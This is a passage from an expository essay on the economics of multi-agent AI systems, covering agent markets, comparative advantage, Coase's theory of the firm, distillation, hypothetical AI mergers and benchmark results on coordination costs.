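| Finance-Agent-Bench | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| FrontierScience-Research | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Cloudcast (cost) | 930 | 673 | 657 |

Qi and colleagues emphasize a rise in the MATH score from 15.9% before training to 57.0% afterwards, but 57.0% was the best run. The average run scored 43.9%, 8 points below the unrestricted agent. The order of the practice problems also mattered. A population that started with the hardest ones finished at about 47%. With another small model, Gemma 2 9B, the market reached 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for the unrestricted agent.

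On Finance-Agent-Bench, even the average run beat the unrestricted agent, by 7.5 points. However, the test set had only 20 tasks, so this lead amounts to one and a half tasks, and the best run's lead to four. The fifth area was computer chip design, where the aim was to reduce a combined measure of energy use and delay. The market averaged 39.3 on this measure across 24 designs, about 9% better than the 43.1 of an unrestricted agent with the same model.

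These comparisons don't isolate the effect of trade. The market's agents improved their prompts on practice problems (100 for MATH), while the unrestricted agent's MATH score is the model's published one. GEA is a fairer comparison because its unrestricted agents also improve, by sharing experience. On Finance-Agent-Bench it scored 50.0%, half a task below the market's mean. A group of restricted agents that debated their answers without a market also scored 50.0%. The market's lead over GEA was clearer on the science problems, where GEA is the single-agent system in the table.

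Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the market one at a time.

| Version of the finance market | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No mutation of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No correction of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is less than one task, and the market still scored higher than the unrestricted agent. Removing the correction of failed agents halved the score. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts based on experience, although the payments help determine which prompts the system rewrites. On MATH, the balance between income and rent made a modest difference. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%.

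The market may also use far more computing power than a single agent. With 14 agents, a three-step task can require 42 decisions about whether to act, in addition to the work itself. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the institute where several of the researchers work, reports that they still plan to compare the market with a single model on an equal computing budget. Until they do, it remains unclear whether an operator should use a market of agents or give one agent more computing time.

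### The generalist and the executor

Qi and colleagues used Finance-Agent-Bench to test whether an agent with every tool would win all the auctions in such a market. They added a generalist with all four tools, which search company filings, search the web, read web pages and retrieve stored documents. The generalist briefly multiplied around the 11th and 12th of the 30 training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent for the rest of training. The filing-search and web-search specialists each grew to roughly five to eight agents.

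Qi and colleagues attribute this to the way the prompts evolved. The filings specialist failed in a few recurring ways, so its prompt gained specific instructions to identify the exact company, type of filing and financial year, and to distinguish a company's total from the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt gathered broad advice about every part of the job, such as splitting up the question, covering every year, checking sources against each other and confirming that the numbers were plausible. This made the generalist more careful throughout but less effective at any one step, so specialists often outbid it.

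This explanation fits the prompts, but a developer could fix the weakness it describes by having a single agent store the filings specialist's instructions and read them only when it searches filings. The generalist also ran on the same model as its rivals, so its only initial advantage was access to more tools. The test shows that wider access alone doesn't guarantee control of a market, but not how specialists would fare against an agent that was better at every step. Such an agent would have no reason to leave them any work, because agents' time isn't scarce here.

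In the science market, the executor took over part of another role's work. Its first prompt gave general advice about deriving results carefully. Over several generations, the prompt gained specific checks, many of which had been the verifiers' job. The executor had to name the governing principle, compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns, test limiting cases and substitute the result back into the original equations.

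Qi and colleagues contrast two training episodes. In the 11th, on a superconductivity problem, the agents took ten steps, three of them by verifiers. In the 33rd, on purifying proteins, a planner, an executor and an answer agent finished in three steps and got full marks. Verifiers were still in the market but judged that they had nothing to add.

The trend is weaker than this pair suggests. The earliest success on the researchers' list, in the 8th episode, also took three steps and used no verifier, while the success in the 36th episode took ten steps and used verifiers twice. Verifiers acted five times in the first five of the ten listed successes and twice in the last five. The problems also differed, so some may have needed less checking.

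Still, it makes sense that the executor took over checking while the generalist failed to take over searching. An executor already has the derivation, and checking its own work avoids handing the problem to another agent and back. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* has a similar result, in which joining neighbouring steps can save more than is gained by giving one of them to a better worker. Searching filings and searching the web have less in common, so combining them saved little and made the prompt less focused.

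These agents could all swap roles by swapping prompts and tools. Without the study's limits, they would all have the same opportunity costs, and trade in Ricardo's sense would bring no gain. The study therefore tests the division of a job into roles, which can help even when the workers are identical because each can concentrate on one part. That benefit does not come from pairing a stronger model with a weaker one.

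### A market with unequal models

*Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. Its system, Agora, combines five models of different strength and price to answer questions about images. Agora estimates how uncertain the current answer is in three respects: what the image shows, what it means and what follows from it. It can then pass each kind of uncertainty from one model to another.

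Suppose that handling one unit of uncertainty costs *c*₁ with the model that has it and *c*₂ with a second model, and that the second model's expertise removes a share *ξ* of it. The system makes the trade if

*c*₂ × (1 − *ξ*) < *c*₁

and the second model has enough capacity. If the second model costs three times as much but removes 80% of the uncertainty, the trade reduces the cost from 1 to 0.6. If it removes only 50%, the cost would rise to 1.5 and no trade takes place. The rule minimizes the total cost to the system, like an operator assigning work on shared hardware. The models don't bargain, and neither keeps a profit.

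On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, Agora scored 79.0% with these trades and 75.5% without them. The best model in its pool scored 70.7% alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model outside the pool, scored 81.7%. On MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, Gemini scored 63.5% and Agora 44.3%. Agora beat Gemini on the other three benchmarks, two of which involve reading text in images, but there it led the best model in its own pool by less than 2 points. Zhang and colleagues show that models with different strengths can gain from sharing work, but that a single better model can outperform them on hard reasoning.

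### Where lasting differences could come from

Trade between AI systems will last only if their relative abilities stay different as they improve. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that limited resources will keep them different. A system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at that task than a system that spreads the same capacity over many. Training on several tasks at once can even make a model worse at each, if the tasks compete for the same parameters. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures with a design and training method specific to that problem. They doubt that an AI also trained to fold laundry could predict protein structures as well.

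They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives this argument little support, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones without any pattern. Real tasks share a lot of structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when they do.

The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it compares systems with equal budgets. A generalist with a hundred times the budget might beat the specialist at the specialist's own task. It would then be like the frontier model in the example of proofs and reviews, better at everything but by different margins. Whether it still bought the specialist's work would depend on what else it could do with its hardware. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that one large model can specialize internally, by sending different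 queries to different subsets of its parameters. That model has only one owner, so its specialization involves no trade.

Margins are likely to remain uneven even for very general systems. Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, point out that a neural network with enough capacity can approximate any function, but some functions take far more computing power or data to learn than others. Which functions these are depends on the network's design.

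The model places all skills on a circle and gives each agent a bell-shaped curve of ability centered on one of them. The area under every curve is the same, so an agent that becomes better at one skill becomes worse at others. A central optimizer adjusts the curves so that the group meets as much of the demand as possible. In one simulation, two countries face demand for two kinds of goods. Without trade, both develop nearly identical, broad abilities, but when they can trade, each specializes in one kind and together they satisfy more of the demand.

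Artis and colleagues describe this as consistent with Ricardo's comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that countries that already differ should trade, but here the differences develop because trade is possible. If AI developers behaved like this, selling to the same customers could make their systems more specialized.

The simulations also show when specialization fades. In one of them, six agents form two groups with a weak link between them, and communication carries a penalty that grows as agents' skills diverge. When the penalty is low, the agents stay diverse. Above a threshold, the members of each group suddenly become nearly identical, although the two groups remain as different as possible. At about a hundred times that level, all six become the same. Specialization is also unnecessary when resources are plentiful. When Artis and colleagues compared agents built on varied hardware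 with agents on uniform hardware, the varied group was close to its maximum productivity with 4 agents. The uniform group needed about 11 to catch up, and after that the two performed equally well.

None of this covers a strong system paired with a weak one, and Artis and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't work for agents that differ substantially in overall skill. The optimizer also acts for the whole group, so no agent ever prefers to do the work itself.

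Competition can push developers towards the same strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a game in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities. A developer gains when its model is more likely to win comparisons with rivals' models, but it pays for what it invests. If all developers are equally good at turning investment into each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths.

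Comparative advantage can prevent this. Suppose developer 1 is four times as effective as developer 2 at improving coding, developer 2 is four times as effective at improving writing, and both capabilities count equally. Let *a* measure a developer's effectiveness at coding and *b* its effectiveness at writing, with diminishing returns to investment *s*. If each developer invests only in its stronger field, that choice can be stable only if

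(*a*₁ × *b*₂) / (*a*₂ × *b*₁) ≥ (1 + *s*₁) × (1 + *s*₂)

In the paper's example, each developer invests 1 unit, so the right side is 4. The left side is 16, and both developers specialize. After investing that unit, each would still get twice the return from a little more investment in its stronger field as from a first investment in its weaker one. With the same costs, a twofold advantage each would be just enough for both to specialize. The left side depends on ratios, as in Ricardo's theory, so it would stay the same if a developer became twice as effective at both capabilities, although that developer's investment might change.

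But developers with different abilities can still make similar products. In another example from Raman and colleagues, two developers have very different production methods, but one capability counts for almost twice as much as the other. Both developers use their own methods to pursue the capability that counts more, and their products end up with almost identical profiles.

Raman and colleagues analyzed ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Developers also improved their models most where they were furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement with the next release.

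The researchers then removed each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty from the ratings, leaving only relative strengths and weaknesses. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 kept the same sign in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. Chance alone would rarely produce so many, although the same model may represent a developer for several quarters. The other 75 changed sign at least once, and relative strengths as a whole first grew and then shrank. The ratings don't account for what an answer costs to produce, so they can't establish which developer has the lower opportunity cost. They suggest that some differences last for years, but that most are too small or unstable to support a lasting division of labour.

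Differences in what agents own may outlast differences in skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to range from general to highly specialized and to trade on a large scale. In their scientific example, trade would continue even if every agent could do all the research itself, because different organizations own the data, simulators and laboratory tools. In their robotics example, a robot can be in only one place, so it may pay another to do a job nearby, and the second robot may pay an online agent for information about whether the price is fair.

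These resources resemble Ricardo's immobile labour much more than a prompt does. The finance experiment's rule that each agent could use only one tool was artificial, but a company that refuses to share its database creates a real restriction of the same kind. Ownership still doesn't guarantee work for a weak agent, because the company could sell database access directly to the strongest agent available instead of using its own.

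## When one model can do the whole team's work

The agents in Qi and colleagues' market paid one another for each step of a task, although they all ran on the same model and a single copy could have taken every step. The economist Ronald Coase raised a similar puzzle about people in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), when he asked why, if prices can coordinate specialized workers, so much work takes place inside companies, where workers change departments because a manager orders it.

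Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, and a long contract can't specify everything the buyer will later want. An employer instead makes one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. But as a company grows, each additional task tends to cost more to organize, and managers make more mistakes in allocating resources. A company therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the market or leaving the work to another company.

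Coase applied this to a company A that buys from a company B. A should take over B's work only if

*C*(A) − *C*(B) < *T*

where *C*(A) and *C*(B) are what the work costs each company to organize and *T* is the cost of trading. For AI systems, the cost of doing the work belongs in the comparison too. In the example of proofs and reviews, the left side is then the gain of 40 reviews from each proof that the owners trade.

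If A and B run on the same model, the work costs the same for both. The left side is then zero, so any trading cost is a reason to use one agent.

### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this case. In the teams it studies, a program decides which agent acts next, and each agent has its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. One model replaces the team by playing every role in a single conversation. At each step, the program adds the next role's instructions, the model responds, and the program adds any tool results.

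The paper proves that the single model reproduces the team's transcript under three conditions. Tools must always have the same effect when they receive the same input. The choice of the next agent must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. And the model must choose its words by a fixed rule, or both versions must use the same random numbers. The proof goes step by step. At the first step, the same model receives the same instructions and text in both versions, so its possible responses have the same probabilities. The program then picks the same next role, and the argument repeats. (If chance plays a part, the two versions match in the probability of each transcript.)

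Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gives similar conditions and lists teams that don't meet them. One agent can't faithfully replace agents that must answer independently in parallel, hold private information, argue opposing sides or run on different models.

The proposition follows almost directly from its assumption that the single model gets the same text at each step as the team's agent would have. In the experiments, the single model usually gets more, because its conversation includes everything the earlier roles wrote. Only testing can show whether the extra text helps or distracts it.

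The single model saves money because it can cache the text it has already processed. Let *L* be the length of the text that an agent needs at a given step, Δ*L* the part that is new since the previous step, and *g* the text that the agent writes. Adding up all the steps, the costs are proportional to

team: Σ (*L* + *g*)

single model: Σ (Δ*L* + *g*)

Suppose a task description has 1,000 tokens and three agents each write 500, with each agent reading everything before it. The team reads 1,000, then 1,500, then 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 in total. A single model reads the 1,000-token description and then 500 new tokens twice, or 2,000 in total. The team and the single model each write 1,500 tokens. The saving grows with the number of steps and disappears if the agents' texts have nothing in common.

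The researchers tested teams designed by two programs. AFlow, an earlier system, searches automatically for a good workflow. OneFlow, which the researchers built, uses one model to propose workflows and a second to criticize their cost. It tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HotpotQA and DROP test question answering.

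| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one model | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1%, $0.20 | 91.1%, $0.20 | 91.6%, $0.03 | 92.1%, $0.02 |
| MBPP | 78.8%, $0.39 | 78.8%, $0.28 | 81.1%, $0.07 | 81.4%, $0.06 |
| GSM8K | 93.6%, $1.13 | 92.9%, $0.70 | 93.0%, $0.62 | 93.3%, $0.39 |
| MATH | 55.6%, $2.34 | 53.8%, $2.04 | 53.4%, $0.82 | 54.1%, $0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1%, $1.44 | 68.4%, $0.53 | 73.5%, $0.28 | 73.5%, $0.28 |
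| DROP | 83.1%, $0.77 | 81.1%, $0.35 | 81.1%, $0.32 | 81.7%, $0.28 |
| Average score, total cost | 78.9%, $6.28 | 77.7%, $4.09 | 79.0%, $2.14 | 79.4%, $1.71 |

Replacing the team with one model cut the total cost by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow. AFlow's average score fell by 1.2 points, mostly because of HotpotQA, and OneFlow's rose by 0.4. A better workflow saved more than a single model did, since OneFlow's team cost 66% less than AFlow's.

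The dollar savings are also estimates, because the researchers couldn't control caching on OpenAI's servers and instead calculated what each conversation would have cost with a perfect cache. When they ran an open model, Qwen-3 8B, with a real cache, using a single model was hardly faster. It cut AFlow's average time per HumanEval problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds but raised OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8. Caching did little more than make up for the longer conversations. However, AFlow's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

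Li had GPT-4o mini play all the team's roles in one response, with a section for each. This replaced three or four calls to the model and used 54% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA.

### A team of two different models

The results so far cover teams whose members all run on the same model. In a pilot study, the OneFlow researchers used AFlow to design teams that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the same generation.

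| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini team | Claude 3.5 Haiku team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| MBPP | 78.8% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| MATH | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.7% |
| HotpotQA | 72.1% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| DROP | 83.1% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Average | 78.9% | 79.6% | 79.5% |

GPT-4o mini led Claude by 5 points on MATH and trailed it by almost as much on MBPP, but the mixed team averaged no more than the Claude team. GPT-4o mini playing every role in OneFlow's workflows did about as well, at 79.4%. Giving each benchmark to the team that did better on it would have averaged 80.8%, but an operator would have to know in advance which team that was.

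Mixed teams also lose the saving from caching, because different models can't share a cache. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes mixed teams as a limit of its own method, because one model can't truly reproduce a team of different models. In Coase's terms, a mixed team has a higher *T*, and the benefit of its members' different strengths has to exceed it. The researchers expect that well-designed mixed teams could achieve this, for instance by sending simple tasks to a small model and complex ones to a strong one. Their pilot is little evidence against this, because it paired two cheap models of similar strength.

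Teams can also fail to use their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models that organized themselves scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on machine-learning benchmarks, partly because the agents compromised between expert and less expert views.

### How many roles one agent can hold

Coase's theory also predicts a limit to how much work one organization should take on, and Li found a similar limit for a single agent. Each role becomes a skill, with a short description and a set of instructions, and the agent picks a skill for each task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200.

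Similar skills caused much of the trouble. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li filled a library of the same size with pairs of similar skills, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. With large libraries, it helped to sort the skills into categories and have the agent pick a category first, much as a company sets up departments. Both models are more than two years old, so current models may handle far more skills, but the difficulty of choosing among them is still a reason against adding another role.

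A single agent's performance also depends on which parts of the team's method it takes over. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, distinguish a team's tools and knowledge from its fixed procedure, such as the order of steps and the rules for moving between them. They gave a single agent the tools and knowledge for estimating causal effects from data, and then added the team's procedure. The procedure raised the agent's normalized score by 19.6 points when the score measured whether it chose the right statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when the score measured the numerical error of its estimates on the same problems.

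Xu and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing repeated attempts at the same problem. When different approaches get very different scores, a good procedure steers the agent towards the better approaches. When different approaches score about equally well, the procedure mainly rules out good alternatives. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of the procedure fell as the link between approach and score weakened (a correlation of −0.80). Xu and colleagues recommend always keeping the tools and knowledge that pass their checks, dropping the messages between agents, and keeping the procedure only where this link is strong.

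### Absorbing a different model's skill

A model can replace a team of its own copies because it already has their abilities. To take over a different model's work, it may first have to learn a new skill. One way to teach it is distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer capabilities from large models to small ones with minimal loss of performance.

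In absorption, the student may be a strong general model and the teacher a specialist. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories have adopted a version of this. They train several expert models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and then distil the experts into the single model that customers use. They do so because using reinforcement learning to make one model good at everything is very complex.

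How well a skill transfers depends on the task and on what the student model is trained on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the outputs of three commercial teacher models. On GSM8K, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' worked solutions. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and only 12.1% to 16.3% after training on worked solutions. A small student may lack the capacity for the harder skill, which would be less of a problem for a strong one.

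A student model can match its teacher's score and still be less reliable. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence that students can lose the teacher's ability to recognize when it is uncertain, resist attacks and handle rare cases. Average scores don't measure these losses. In one study of models that analyze code, the student's performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285% more than the teacher's. Tests that changed a program's form but not its function found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed.

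Some of this loss may come from learning across different model families. *aiXamine* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Distillation often has two stages. The student first imitates the teacher's text, then writes its own and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities. The second stage works only if both models divide text into the same tokens. Without the second stage, the student never gets feedback on its own mistakes and becomes overconfident.

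*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports more favourable results from using distillation in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. With a teacher of only 0.7 billion parameters, the student became 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better on other text. Distillation can therefore help a student generalize better, even when it copies poorly.

Absorbing a rival's skill is harder than combining one's own experts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up and doesn't give it a way to overtake. It is also unclear how much developers have gained this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of training on Claude's outputs, but Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the samples were very few.

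Absorbing a specialist's skill may not be worthwhile even if the strong model can copy it perfectly. The one-time cost of training has to be less than the total saving on later tasks. If training costs 1,000 units and each task then costs 2 units less than buying it from the specialist, the savings cover the training cost after 500 tasks. If the strong model needs so much hardware that each task costs more than the specialist's price plus the cost of trading, absorption never becomes worthwhile.

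### Merging agents with different goals

When one system takes over another's task, the second loses a customer but keeps its own goals and resources, whereas in a merger neither agent continues separately. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do.

Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and sometimes miss good deals because each lacks information that the other has. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the new company has managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid this by jointly building a third AI and giving it all their information and assets. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two AIs' utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how well it meets their goals, the new AI would maximize

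*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. The two AIs would have to check the new one only once, while they were building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The choice depends on how long the agents expect to deal with each other. Let *V* be the one-time cost of negotiating, building and checking the successor, *A* its internal cost of coordination per period, and *T* the cost of trading per period. Over *n* periods, merging is cheaper than trading if

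*V* + *n* × *A* < *n* × *T*

If *V* is 2,000, *A* is 1 and *T* is 5, the merger breaks even after 500 periods, or later if the agents value the future less than the present. Even if a merger reduces the total cost, each agent must expect the successor to serve its goals at least as well as continued trade would.

Dai soon found such cases himself. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined one AI that succeeds only if paperclips make up at least 60% of the accessible universe and another that needs the same share for staples. They can't both succeed, and a war could make both fail. If they built a successor that gave equal weight to both goals, it would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even by a tiny margin, and abandon the other. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. The two could instead toss a coin and build a successor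 with the winner's goal, if both trusted the coin and the loser couldn't back out.

Dai's second example involves two AIs with different beliefs. They find a safe whose contents each values at 3 units. Trying a combination costs 2 units, and each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its own guess, from which it expects 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from either, and try neither, so both AIs would reject the merger. The successor's caution may be wiser, since at most one guess can be right, but each AI expects its own guess to be the right one.

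Disagreements about value also prevent mergers between companies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of Groupon, which turned down Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. The essay also argues that compromises inevitably reflect each side's power, so a weak AI could expect its goals to get little weight in the successor's. A merger replaces many small bargains with one very large one. An agent that gets a bad deal in repeated trade can ask for better terms next time, but after a merger it no longer exists to do so.

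Verification may be the harder problem. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine, and that they might learn as little from each other's source code as people do from each other's brain scans. Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI during construction than to find out what code an existing one is running. That is plausible if the builders write the new AI's goals in directly, but if they have to train it as a neural network, they may be unable to tell what goals it has learned. Each AI would also need proof that the other had handed over everything and kept no hidden copy of itself. If no practical check exists, *V* is too high for a merger, whereas trading partners can start with small exchanges and stop at the first sign of cheating.

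Dai suggested that minds unable to build a successor together could each modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. He recognized that this might stop short of complete unity, because once only two groups remained, there would be no third party left.

### Specialized parts and separate agents

Division of labour doesn't require separate agents. On the six benchmarks above, GPT-4o mini averaged 72.9% when it answered each question directly and 79.4% when it played every role in OneFlow's workflows. None of this gain came from using separate agents. Someone who owned both models in the proofs-and-reviews example could also reach the total of 70 proofs and 800 reviews without trade.

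The economist Maurice Dobb argued that firms exist because specialized work needs something to coordinate it. Coase replied that prices can already do that, so specialization alone can't explain why firms exist. It can't explain why markets exist either, since a manager can also coordinate specialists. Comparative advantage shows which AI system should do which work, but it doesn't show that the systems will have different owners or goals. An argument that many independent AIs will persist therefore needs another reason for them to stay separate.

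*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that there may be no such reason. People need markets because they can't copy skills from one brain to another or combine their minds. AIs might share what they learn by copying parameters, so in the essay's view they may not "remain separate enough to need trade". It also claims that AI models can almost be ranked in a single order of ability, with frontier models best at nearly everything. The pilot's two models don't fit such a ranking, since each was clearly better than the other at something.

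Readers of the essay raised the stronger objection that each job needs its own background information, which may be confidential or too much for one agent to hold along with everything else. Both are good reasons to run many agents, but only confidentiality is a reason for them to have different owners. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company in which millions of AI copies fill specialized roles and share everything they learn, so that from outside it looks like a single intelligence.

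In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued in 2019 that companies staffed by AIs could grow far larger than today's. Human companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, most of the costs of conflicting interests would disappear. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

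That conclusion follows only if AI lowers the cost of organizing work more than it lowers the cost of trading. Coase observed that the telephone made it easier to manage distant workers, which favours larger firms, but could also make it easier to deal with other firms, which favours smaller ones. AI agents that can cheaply find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries would have both effects.

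## What coordination costs when agents work as a team

Coase's comparison between organizing work and buying it depends on the cost of trading, and for AI agents much of that cost comes from communicating and checking.

### How checking uses up the gain

In the example of proofs and reviews, the frontier model writes a proof in 0.1 hours and its owner trades the proof for 20 reviews. Each review therefore takes 0.005 hours of the frontier model's time, compared with 0.01 hours if it did the review itself. If the frontier model also has to check each review, and checking takes half as long as reviewing, the total rises to 0.01 hours per review and the trade saves no time.

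More generally, at *r* reviews per proof a bought review costs 0.1/*r* hours before checking. Buying saves time only if

*s* < 1 − 10/*r*

where *s* is the time needed to check a review as a share of the time needed to do one. At 20 reviews per proof the limit is 50%. At 50, where the small model's owner gives up its entire gain, the limit is 80%. If checking takes longer than that, no exchange rate can rescue the trade.

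The limit is lower when some of the work is poor. Suppose checking takes a quarter as long as reviewing, so that each bought review uses 0.0075 hours. If one review in four is useless, each usable review uses 0.01 hours, and the gain is zero again.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. If a reviewer reports a mistake in a piece of software, the frontier model can look at the line in question. But when the reviewer finds no mistakes, the frontier model may have to review the software again to be sure. Checking only a sample takes less work but misses some errors.

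### One agent compared with four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues, mostly from Google and MIT, measured the benefits and drawbacks of teamwork more broadly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, later revised). The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture (the way the agents are organized). It ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, testing each model in all five architectures.

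In the main experiments, every agent in a team ran on the same model. A turn is one round of reasoning and response. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's 7.2 turns.

| Architecture | How the agents work | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
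| Decentralized | Agents debate their answers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator divides the task and reviews the results | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator leads, and workers also message each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Centralized and decentralized teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent but succeeded about as often. Independent teams had the lowest overhead but the worst results. Their agents never checked one another's work, which saved turns but left mistakes in the final answer.

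The results behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
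| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%. Without the financial benchmark, it would have been about −15%.

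Kim and colleagues compared records of the agents' work to find out why finance and crafting differed so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, then followed further leads one at a time, but its search was too narrow. A centralized team gave regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

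A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, place six pieces of diorite in the grid and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Only the third agent's work was necessary, so dividing the task just added work.

Kim and colleagues tried to give every architecture the same amount of compute. They matched the maximum number of iterations and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for all systems. When the token budget is fixed, every message agents send each other leaves fewer tokens for reasoning.

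The matching seems to have been loose, however. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. Single agents and hybrid teams succeeded at similar rates, but single agents achieved about five times as much success per token, which suggests that hybrid teams used almost five times as many tokens. Extra computing may therefore explain part of the teams' gain in finance, though it can't explain why they did worse in crafting.

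### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above this threshold, extra agents tend to hurt. An agent that already succeeds at most tasks has less to gain from help, but the team's overhead remains.

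On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and at most 55% in a team. In 15 of 16 combinations of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent.

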